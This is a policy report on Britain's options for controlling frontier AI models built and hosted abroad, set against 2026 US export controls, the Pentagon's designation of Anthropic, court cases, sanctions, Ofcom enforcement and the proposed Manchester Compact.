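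No public order required any of this. OpenAI called the limit voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including partners abroad and people defending networks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

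This is the closest real example of the pre-release case. Officials got a delay without proving anything to a court. But the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused. A similar request from a government that had never issued such an order would carry less weight.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since the winter. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but the terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this wording, and the company refused.

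On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, officials ordered Claude removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restriction covers the department and its contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and the restriction does not affect the public.

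The department made two designations, each under a different law, which is why the courts later reached different results. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identifies the laws as section 3252 of the law on the armed forces and section 4713 of the law on public contracts. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 Act on supply-chain security, and challenges under that Act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic fought the other designation before a trial judge in California.

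| Date in 2026 | Section 3252, in California | Section 4713, in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | The judge temporarily blocks the designation | Anthropic asks the appeals court to review the designation |
| April | The government appeals | The court refuses to pause the designation |
| August | The judge finds the designation unlawful | Case continues |
| September | The government maintains that the ruling does not affect the other case | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
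| October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The Californian judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court ruled that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 Act. The two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that updates a model after selling it, as almost all developers do.

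Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions under different laws, as the government had argued in a filing summarised in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The other designation was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon despite the August victory.

In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a company is hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

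The appeals court did not rule until three weeks after the order's 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which passed on 2 September. In April the court had declined to pause the designation because it thought the company's financial loss mattered less than the risk of judges managing military technology during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported.

### Is this a licensing system in practice?

On 13 October the policy analyst Adam Conner argued in the legal publication Lawfare that the administration had created a "de facto" licensing system, one that existed in practice but not in law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government had still not published the framework required by the June order. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter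 to Britain because AISI needs American companies to give it early access to their models.

Conner had made the full argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, though he accepts that no single step created a licence. The "voluntary" framework carries an implied threat, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. Officials have also used the language of licensing. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

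Conner's think tank leans towards the Democrats, but some conservatives agree with him. One of them writes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order set up an involuntary approval system that was presented as voluntary.

There are good arguments that this is not a licensing system. The order expressly disclaims licensing, and the White House said at the time that it was not overseeing AI models, because that would discourage free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding. A licensing system normally has an application, a published standard and a penalty for going without a licence, and as far as outsiders can tell, the framework has none of these. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's delay was shorter. Both interventions came in one month and were prompted by a sudden improvement in hacking ability, so they could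 be a temporary response rather than a system.

It is more accurate to say that developers need the government's goodwill to launch a powerful model, but not yet its formal permission. A developer could test whether the scheme is really voluntary by releasing a covered model without consulting anyone. If the government did nothing, Conner's argument would look much weaker, but a company with billions of dollars at stake is unlikely to try it.

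A formal licence might even be better for developers, because it would set out what they had to prove and by when, and they could appeal against a refusal. Anthropic said on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the letter Anthropic received "standardless".

### Speed, secrecy and political misuse

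| | Legal force | Speed | What the public could read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | None | 60 days to design | The order, but not the framework | Reportedly complete in August |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Licence required, with penalties | Immediate | Press reports of the letters, and Anthropic's account | Lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 request | None | Before release | Press reports and OpenAI's account | Approved after 12 days |
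| Supply-chain designation | Binding on the Pentagon and its contractors | Up to 180 days | Court documents | Upheld in September |

The government issued the export letter extremely quickly, and a government facing a real emergency would want that speed. This was possible because the law let one official act without a hearing, a technical review or the agreement of other departments, so nobody had to test the evidence first. The Pentagon's process was slower, but Anthropic complains that it also skipped the step at which the company could have replied.

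Secrecy made the decisions harder to judge. Some of it may be justified, but Tech Policy Press argues that officials could publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as the government does for computer chip exports. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

The government could undo the export controls quickly because both models were closed, so Anthropic only had to turn access back on. Restoring customers' confidence is harder, because a British company choosing a supplier now has to consider that an American official could suddenly cut off the best model.

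Political misuse is a reasonable suspicion, but it is unproven. The export letter went to Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration in court, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the government was trying to hurt the company. But two weeks later the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and Anthropic itself called the order a "misunderstanding". Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

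His stronger point is that secret rules would allow a president to let one political party's campaign use a new model before an election while keeping it from the other, or to delay one company's launch while approving a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but both would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

### What Britain could copy

A British government could adopt a fixed testing period without passing a law. Even 15 days, half the American period, would be a large improvement on the four days AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra. The period would still be voluntary, but developers have already accepted a similar one in the United States, so it would be awkward for them to say it was impossible in Britain.

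Staged release is also worth copying. If testers find a serious problem, ministers could ask the developer to give defenders such as hospitals, banks and power companies access to the model first. Britain should choose those organisations by published criteria. The American list was secret and left out foreign defenders who faced the same attackers.

British ministers can also use the Procurement Act 2023 to put a supplier that threatens national security on a list barring it from public contracts. This would protect only the government's own systems. The Pentagon case is a warning against using such a power to win a dispute over contract terms, because it then becomes hard to separate real security reasons from the dispute.

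The June letter shows why any power Parliament created to stop a release should come with a technical check within days, an expiry date and a quick appeal. Conner proposes similar limits for Congress, including compulsory disclosure and court review. He sees the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt at some of these limits.

Britain could not issue an order with the same force as the American one. Anthropic's headquarters, executives and many of its staff are in the United States, so it had to obey even an order it thought was wrong. Without permission to serve foreigners, it would have lost every market outside America, and it could not avoid the order by moving its service abroad. If a British minister sent the same letter, Anthropic could comply by withdrawing from Britain and continuing to operate everywhere else.

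If a model were hosted abroad, Britain would have to hope that Washington used its power on Britain's behalf. In June, US officials acted for American reasons and refused Britain's request for an exception. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, even the US letter would have come three days too late.

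## How far can Britain control AI built and run abroad?

Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, so it depends on American and Chinese ones, as Smith pointed out in October 2026. It also has little AI computing capacity, since Europe as a whole hosts only 5% of the world's total, according to CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*.

British cyber defenders depend on foreign models too. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. If Britain lost access to American models, it would lose that kind of help.

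### Making a rule and enforcing it

Parliament can pass laws about what companies do anywhere in the world, and British courts will apply them if the wording is clear. Enforcing them is harder, because British officials cannot search offices or seize servers in the United States without American consent. A foreign company will therefore weigh the burden of obeying a British order against what it could lose in Britain by ignoring it, such as its London office, bank accounts or sales.

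Britain has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because both employ people in London, but it has almost none over a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no British staff or paying customers. The same problem would affect the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's powers over critical suppliers, since a regulator can designate a foreign company as critical much more easily than it can punish one.

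The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside its borders. Britain could copy this rule at little expense. Officials would then know whom to call and where to send legal papers, though the rule would not make a hostile company obey.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the main exception, because its headquarters are in London, although Google's American parent, Alphabet, owns it. If it were the developer in the pre-release case, many of the people who built and tested the model would be subject to British law. A new Act could require them to hand over the test results and stop work on the launch, and a court could punish anyone who refused. Ministers can also easily speak to the company informally. Andy Burnham spoke to its chair, Sir Demis Hassabis, two days before announcing his plans for AI on 30 November.

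But Alphabet could move the weights and the final decision to its staff in America, then launch the model from there. Google's large business in Britain would make Alphabet reluctant to defy ministers openly, unless the US government wanted the launch to go ahead. If ministers used such a power often, Alphabet would have a reason to move researchers abroad, and Britain would lose the one frontier developer it can easily reach.

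### Five kinds of pressure

| Lever | Foreign-hosted case | Open-weight case | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sales or government contracts | Could make the developer respond quickly to British reports of abuse | Could bind British hosts and public bodies, but not a publisher that sells nothing in Britain | Use a foreign reseller or a different model |
| Fines | Too slow to stop the attack, but might improve safeguards afterwards | Little use if the publisher has nothing in Britain | Keep assets elsewhere and refuse to pay |
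| Blocking | No effect on criminals who are abroad | Slows down casual users | Disguise the user's location, or find another download site |
| Sanctions | Punish the criminals and their suppliers, if officials can identify them | Stop payments to a publisher that may not need any | Use new names and front companies |
| Export controls | None, because the model was never in Britain | Useful only before publication, if the weights are in Britain | Build the model elsewhere |

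### Conditions on sales and government contracts

Parliament could ban companies from selling frontier models in Britain unless they met certain conditions, such as testing by AISI. The government can already write similar conditions into its own contracts. For models hosted abroad, the most useful condition would require the developer to respond to the NCSC at any hour and suspend accounts that were attacking British networks. The developer would be promising to act on any account, so this would help even if the criminals were not government customers. If the developer broke its promise, the government could stop paying without persuading a foreign court.

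The developer might decide the government contract was not worth the trouble. Departments could then pay more for a weaker model, or have fewer suppliers to choose from. A condition on all sales would put more money at stake, but it would need an Act, and a developer that disliked the terms could withdraw from Britain. Either kind of condition would have more effect if several countries adopted it, since Britain is only one of many markets.

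### Are foreign companies paying their fines?

The best evidence comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers foreign websites with British users. By 6 October 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total, according to a letter to peers (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Four of the sites that had not paid blocked British visitors and three carried on unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

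4chan, an American forum, says it has no staff or equipment outside the United States. When Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator, asked it to pay a £520,000 fine, its lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports. 4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington, but a judge dismissed the case in September because American law protects foreign government bodies from most lawsuits, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

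That ruling will not help Ofcom collect the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026), quotes the judge as noting that 4chan could ask American courts for protection if Ofcom tried to enforce a judgment in the United States. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Two bills before Congress would also let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. A British AI regulator could face similar lawsuits if either bill passed with broad enough wording.

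The largest AI developers would probably behave differently from the small, risky sites that received most of Ofcom's early fines. Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay because they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. Big companies also tend to fight the regulator in court instead of ignoring it. In October Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Meta has separately challenged the use of worldwide revenue to set fines, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. An AI law that based fines on worldwide revenue could face the same challenge.

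A penalty can also change a company's behaviour, whether or not the company pays. In September a pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined its owner £730,000. But introducing age checks is a much smaller change than abandoning the launch of a frontier model.

### Blocking a service

If a foreign site ignores the rules, Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to it. Ofcom would normally first seek an order against businesses that support the site, such as payment or advertising companies. If that has failed or would be unlikely to prevent significant harm, section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the court order internet providers and app stores to impede access. The order must be proportionate and have an end date. As far as possible, it must affect only British users and not disrupt other internet services.

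Ministers could not use this power to block a model for helping criminals hack companies. Ofcom must show that a service has breached its duties under the Act, which mostly concern illegal content, children's safety and fraudulent advertising. The Act can cover some AI products, since Ofcom has an investigation involving Grok, an American-built AI model (Ofcom, 2026). But Parliament would have to pass a new law to let courts block a model on security grounds.

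Ofcom's experience suggests how to write that law. Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order once a site has stopped breaking the rules, even if the owner could easily start again. An urgent interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths warns that a court-led process would not be particularly fast, even with the changes Ofcom wants. It might well take longer than the attack in the foreign-hosted case.

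The more basic problem in that case is that a British block only stops people in Britain from reaching the model. If the criminals are in another country, their requests travel from there to the developer's data centre, and the commands that attack British companies arrive from an ordinary rented server. None of this traffic has to pass through the block. Ministers would disconnect British businesses, including those using the model to defend themselves, without stopping the attack.

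Criminals in Britain could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. After a pro-suicide forum blocked most British visitors in July, Ofcom said it could take no further legal action, although people could still get in through VPNs (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). A block could also accidentally disrupt unrelated services, since many models run on large cloud platforms that host thousands of them.

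Blocking would be more useful against a product aimed at ordinary British consumers, many of whom would not bother to get round it. Internet providers could block the main download page for an open-weight model. That might keep some careless users from getting the model, but an attacker needs only one copy.

### Sanctions

The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers freeze assets that a foreign person or company holds in Britain, and make it a crime to pay that person or company. Regulations made in 2020 let ministers use these powers against anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in serious cyberattacks. Britain sanctioned the leader of the ransomware gang LockBit in May 2024 and Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had supplied the gang, in February 2025.

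These measures make it harder for criminals to collect ransoms and buy services from law-abiding companies. But the government has to name the people or groups it is targeting, and investigators may not know who they are until months after an attack. People who live beyond the reach of British police may also not care much about a British travel ban.

Ministers could in theory sanction an AI developer to block its service, which would be faster than using the Online Safety Act. Regulations on Russia already require internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to block services run by certain sanctioned organisations. Ministers can bring sanctions regulations into force before Parliament votes, but they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them.

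However, sanctions would force every British customer, including hospitals and banks, to stop paying the developer. Sanctions might be justified if a company knowingly sold its model to attackers or worked for a hostile state. Using them against an American developer that had merely been careless would be very hard to explain to the US government.

### British export controls

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, including by email. Deliberately evading the controls can lead to up to ten years in prison. The control lists already cover some quantum and chip technology. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in certain countries, including China. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was a broader measure of this kind.

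Ministers could add model weights and training methods to the export control lists, but the controls would affect only technology that leaves Britain. Google DeepMind would be the most important company covered. In the pre-release case, if the weights were still in Britain, a licence requirement could stop the company from sending them to its American parent to avoid British control.

Where a company's British and American researchers work together every day, requiring an export licence for each exchange of code would make their jobs almost impossible. A general licence for transfers to the United States would solve that problem, but it would also let the company move its models beyond Britain's control. Ministers could instead require licences only for the finished weights of the most dangerous models. Universities and start-ups would then face less paperwork, though someone would have to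 decide which models qualified before the company moved them.

Export controls normally exclude technology already in the public domain, so they would not stop anyone from sharing a model after its developer had published the weights.

### What stricter rules might cost

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It estimated that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States.

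The researchers then used public sources to identify the most likely causes, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. Data protection law seemed to be the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Image, audio and video features ran into more problems than text. Nine other cases were mainly due to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

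These figures offer only weak support for the idea that a frontier AI law would deprive Britain of the newest models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data ended before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Companies rarely explain a delay in full, so GovAI may have misjudged why some releases were late. The study also left out Chinese developers, and its simple percentages give a minor model the same weight as a flagship.

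Other results in the study suggest that the practical harm was smaller than the 7% figure implies. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build applications on it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, the highest rate of the four companies. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four delayed or withheld a public release in Britain or the EU.

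John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still wants British and European policymakers to consider the risk of delays when they write rules, according to Euronews (2026). GovAI adds that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. Britain's loss of access to Anthropic's best models for 18 days is good evidence for that, because Britain had not passed any frontier AI law.

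The US government could also retaliate through trade. Graham Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that many American politicians already see British online safety law as an attempt to regulate companies outside Britain. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. The next month he threatened a trade investigation after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion.

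The US may not carry out its threat of tariffs, and ministers cannot know in advance which rules would provoke them. A duty to report serious incidents would be easier to defend than a large fine or a block, particularly since Trump's own AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. If Britain angered Washington, the restrictions on chips could hurt more than tariffs, because British data centres need American chips to run any advanced model, including a British one.

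### Cooperation with developers and Washington

Britain depends much more on cooperation than on any of these powers, but AISI's voluntary access to models failed twice in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that early that month Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

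The Trump administration asked the companies to keep these models from AISI, before changing its mind in October. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted American officials to test the models first, according to a Politico report described by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. A senior American official said that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

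The British and American testing institutes signed an agreement to work together in April 2024, but it was not a treaty and did not prevent the September dispute. Britain could ask Washington to promise in writing not to interrupt AISI's access again. In return, it can offer results that American officials may not have, such as those from AISI's tests of hardened networks. These tests are useful to both governments, which may be a better argument for access than any British law.

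The legal basis for police cooperation is stronger. Under an agreement in force since October 2022, British investigators can obtain data from American communications companies in serious criminal cases without going through the US government each time. In the foreign-hosted case, they could try to use the agreement to get the attackers' account records, although it may not cover every AI service. They would still need the developer or American officials to shut the accounts down.

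### The Manchester Compact

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham first proposed a global AI deal in September, with Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and gave it four principles. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

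| Principle | What it asks for | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | Who must be able to stop a system, and how quickly |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents fast | What counts as an incident, and which governments hear about it |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see |
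| AI for good | Models serve science and medicine and stay away from bad actors | Whether developers may still publish weights |

The last principle could cause the most trouble. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors, according to the transcript published by Liam Byrne. Taken literally, this would rule out open-weight releases of powerful models, since developers can't control who downloads them. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models and would have a strong commercial reason to object.

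As of 30 November the compact had no published text, no list of countries willing to sign and no penalty for breaking it. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so each country would have to turn the principles into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government intends to seek this agreement before introducing a British AI law. Long negotiations could therefore leave Britain with neither an international agreement nor its own AI law in the meantime.

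A deal may well be delayed. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a summary of a Politico report of 4 December, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and disagreements within the government as obstacles, and describes the timetable as very tight. The phrase "coalition of the willing" in its headline suggests that Britain might go ahead with fewer countries. A deal without China would leave out many open-weight developers, and one without the United States would leave out the companies that matter most when AI is hosted abroad.

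Burnham has some support from the industry. He told MPs that people in the leading companies had said intervention was needed. Separately, the King has brought AI leaders together in a process that produced voluntary principles on 4 December, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

A narrower agreement might help Britain sooner than a full compact. Governments could exchange emergency contacts for each frontier developer and promise to pass on, within an hour, any request to suspend an attacker's accounts. They could do this without first agreeing on open weights or on what makes a model too dangerous to release.

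## What would the courts allow, and what would politics allow?

A large AI developer that received an order from a British minister would probably obey it and then challenge it in court. Even if the danger was real, a judge could cancel the order because the minister had used the wrong power or treated the company unfairly. But no case would reach a judge unless ministers were willing to give orders, and during 2026 they were often reluctant even to ask for the powers to do so.

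### What a judge would ask

A court conducting a judicial review does not decide for itself whether a model is dangerous. It examines how the minister reached the decision.

| Ground | What the court asks | How an AI order could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Does an Act allow this order, for this purpose? | The minister uses a power over electricity supplies to stop an attack on hospitals |
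| Fair procedure | Did the company know the case against it and have a chance to answer? | The minister had three weeks and never contacted the company |
| Rationality | Could a reasonable minister have decided this on the evidence? | The evidence applies equally to five other models |
| Proportionality | Does the order do more harm than its aim justifies? | The minister closes a whole site when disconnecting one customer would do |

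Rationality is usually easy for a minister to show, because judges accept that sensible people can disagree. Proportionality is harder to show, and courts test for it when an Act requires it, as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would for directions, or when an order interferes with certain human rights. The judge then asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the order helps to achieve it, whether something less drastic would have worked, and whether the benefit to the public justifies the harm to the company.

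A company must bring its claim promptly, and normally within three months. In an urgent case it can ask a judge within hours to suspend the order until a full hearing. The judge would compare the harm of leaving an unlawful order in force for a few weeks with the harm of suspending a lawful one. If the government had credible evidence that people might die, the company would almost certainly lose at that stage. Even if the company won the full case, the order might remain in force for a time. Since 2022 judges have been able to delay the effect of a ruling, which could give ministers time to replace a defective order.

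### The bank that the Treasury singled out

The closest precedent comes from sanctions on Iran. In October 2009 the Treasury used the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 to ban Britain's financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because the bank had allegedly served companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. Parliament approved the order. The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, but in June 2013 the Supreme Court quashed the order in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*.

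The judges found, by six votes to three, that the procedure was unfair. The order was aimed at named companies and did them serious damage, so the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its reply first. It had no good practical reason for not doing so. The bank's right to go to court afterwards did not make up for this, because by then it had lost business.

The judges also found, by five votes to four, that the order was irrational and disproportionate. The Treasury argued in court that an Iranian bank might unknowingly help to finance the nuclear programme. But any Iranian bank posed that risk, and the Treasury had not explained why it targeted Bank Mellat and not its competitors. The four dissenting judges thought ministers were entitled to conclude that cutting off one large bank would still do some good.

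An AI company would rely heavily on this judgment. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In a British court, a company could use the same point to argue that the minister had singled it out arbitrarily. The minister would need to show a relevant difference, such as an ability that no other available model had, or safeguards that failed more often than a competitor's. The narrow vote suggests a reasonable explanation might be enough.

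Parliament's approval did not protect the Treasury's order, because the court was reviewing the minister's decision to make it. Courts cannot quash an Act, however, so an AI Act passed in a day that named a company would be safer from challenge than an order against that company under a general Act, though it would be a worrying way to make law.

In November 2011 the Treasury cut off all Iranian banks, which avoided the problem of singling one out but affected many more businesses. The AI equivalent would be a published threshold that applied to every developer. The courts can also be slow. The 2009 order had expired years before the Supreme Court ruled on it, and a delay that long would span several generations of AI models.

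### National security and secret evidence

Courts give ministers more room on national security than on most subjects, because ministers have access to intelligence and answer to Parliament for the consequences. In 1984 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the government's ban on trade unions at GCHQ, its electronic spying agency. The judges said ministers would normally have had to consult the unions first, but accepted that doing so might have provoked strikes and endangered national security.

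More recent cases have also favoured the government. In November 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment firm LetterOne, which ministers had forced under the National Security and Investment Act to sell a British broadband company. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to one, an asset freeze on Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. The majority thought ministers were better placed than judges to assess whether sanctions on individuals would put pressure on Russia.

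Judges tend to defer to a minister's prediction about a threat, but less often to the minister's reasons for not letting the company make its case or for treating similar companies differently. An AI order would be hardest to challenge in court if AISI had tested the model, the minister had read the results, and officials had recorded why milder measures would not work. A government that wrote down its reasons only after the company sued would have a much weaker case.

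Some of the evidence might be too sensitive to show the company. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hold part of a case in secret. The company and its lawyers leave the room, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on the company's behalf. Once the advocate has seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the company without permission. This is a serious handicap in a dispute about software, because the advocate may not know which technical questions to ask.

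Earlier in the Bank Mellat litigation, the Court of Appeal ruled that the bank had to receive enough information to answer the main allegations. The Supreme Court later held a short secret hearing and found that the secret material made no difference to the result. Ministers would have a good case for withholding intelligence about a criminal group or the details of a working attack. They would find it harder to justify withholding test results from the model's developer, which could run many of the same tests itself.

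### Property and compensation

The Human Rights Act 1998 lets British courts enforce the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property of companies as well as people. Bank Mellat's case shows that a foreign company can rely on these rights. But the state may interfere with property if the law allows it and the interference strikes a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's.

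If the state permanently takes property, it must normally pay compensation reasonably related to the property's value. If it only restricts how the owner uses the property, it often pays nothing. Switching off a server for two days or delaying a launch for a month would be a restriction, while destroying the only copy of a model's weights would be much closer to taking property.

Expected profits generally do not count as property. In 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled on claims by solar energy companies whose business had suffered when ministers proposed to cut subsidies early. It held that the companies' signed contracts were protected, but not the contracts they hoped to win. An AI developer that lost a month's lead over a competitor would probably struggle to show that the lead was its property, even if it was worth billions.

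An unlawful order can be much more expensive. After its victory, Bank Mellat sued the Treasury for more than £1 billion, and the Treasury settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum. A government that blocked a leading AI product could face a claim at least as large, although judges do not have to award damages for a breach of human rights, and British law gives no general right to compensation for a minister's unlawful decision.

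Parliament can also change what the government owes after the fact. In 1964 the House of Lords ruled that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma during the Second World War. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively cancelled the right to payment. A modern government would find this harder to defend under the European Convention on Human Rights. Alex Sobel's proposed shutdown clause would be fairer, because it would let the High Court order compensation.

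### An order in the UK-hosted case

The courts would very probably uphold an order to disconnect the attackers' machines if ministers used a power that covered the data centre's owner. There would be no time for a formal hearing, so a phone call to the owner would be enough. Ministers should still give written reasons within a day or two and consider any reply, because they can skip steps only while the situation is urgent.

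The order would also pass the proportionality test easily if it named particular machines. If it closed the whole site, the judge would ask why officials had not disconnected just one customer. In the first hour, officials could have a good answer if they did not yet know which customer it was, but by the third day the judge would want to know what they had done to find out.

Innocent customers are more likely to sue than the attackers, and the law treats these customers unequally. A private company in the same building could argue under the Human Rights Act that the shutdown had interfered with its property, but an NHS trust that had lost its patient records could not, because public bodies cannot rely on that Act. Only an Act of Parliament that included a compensation scheme would reliably cover both.

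### An order in the pre-release case

An order to hold back a model would probably fail today, because no existing power clearly covers it. If Parliament created one, the company could still challenge each use of it, and ministers would have fewer excuses than during an attack. *Bank Mellat* would apply in full, because they would have weeks to send the company the test results, hear its experts and consider its proposals.

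The company would then offer something milder than a ban, such as releasing the model first to hospitals and banks, limiting each customer's requests, or adding a filter that blocks hacking requests. If ministers refused without explaining why these measures were too weak, a court could quash the order as disproportionate. The order would be much easier to defend if AISI had tested the filter and quickly bypassed it.

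A short delay would be easier to defend in court than an open-ended one. A 30-day order to allow more tests does limited harm to the company, and the court would probably defer to officials who said they needed the time. By the third renewal, the judge would expect new evidence. If the company wanted to publish the weights, the argument for waiting would be stronger because the release couldn't be reversed. A developer might also argue that publishing weights is free expression, but ministers could reply that they were restricting what the model could do, not the expression of an opinion.

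The main legal obstacle to such an order is therefore the lack of an Act of Parliament authorising it, rather than the courts.

### How the government's position moved

Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, but on 26 January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained that the government had published neither a draft bill nor the promised consultation, according to Westminster Brief. Three days later, peers heard a call for an international moratorium on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Liz Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

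That remained the message into the summer. On 8 June, the Technology Secretary called AI an engine of economic and hard power and said the government was "determined to win for Britain" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). She also mentioned dealing with the risks. On 22 June, Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister.

Andy Burnham entered Downing Street on 20 July. Chatham House had expected him to be less vocal on technology than Starmer (*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a harsher international environment (*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, 2026). He soon raised AI's rank in government by letting the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet.

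In early September ministers refused to bring AI developers into the cyber bill, to create a shutdown power, or to support Sobel's ban on superintelligence. Their language had softened by 23 September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed a newspaper article setting out his approach.

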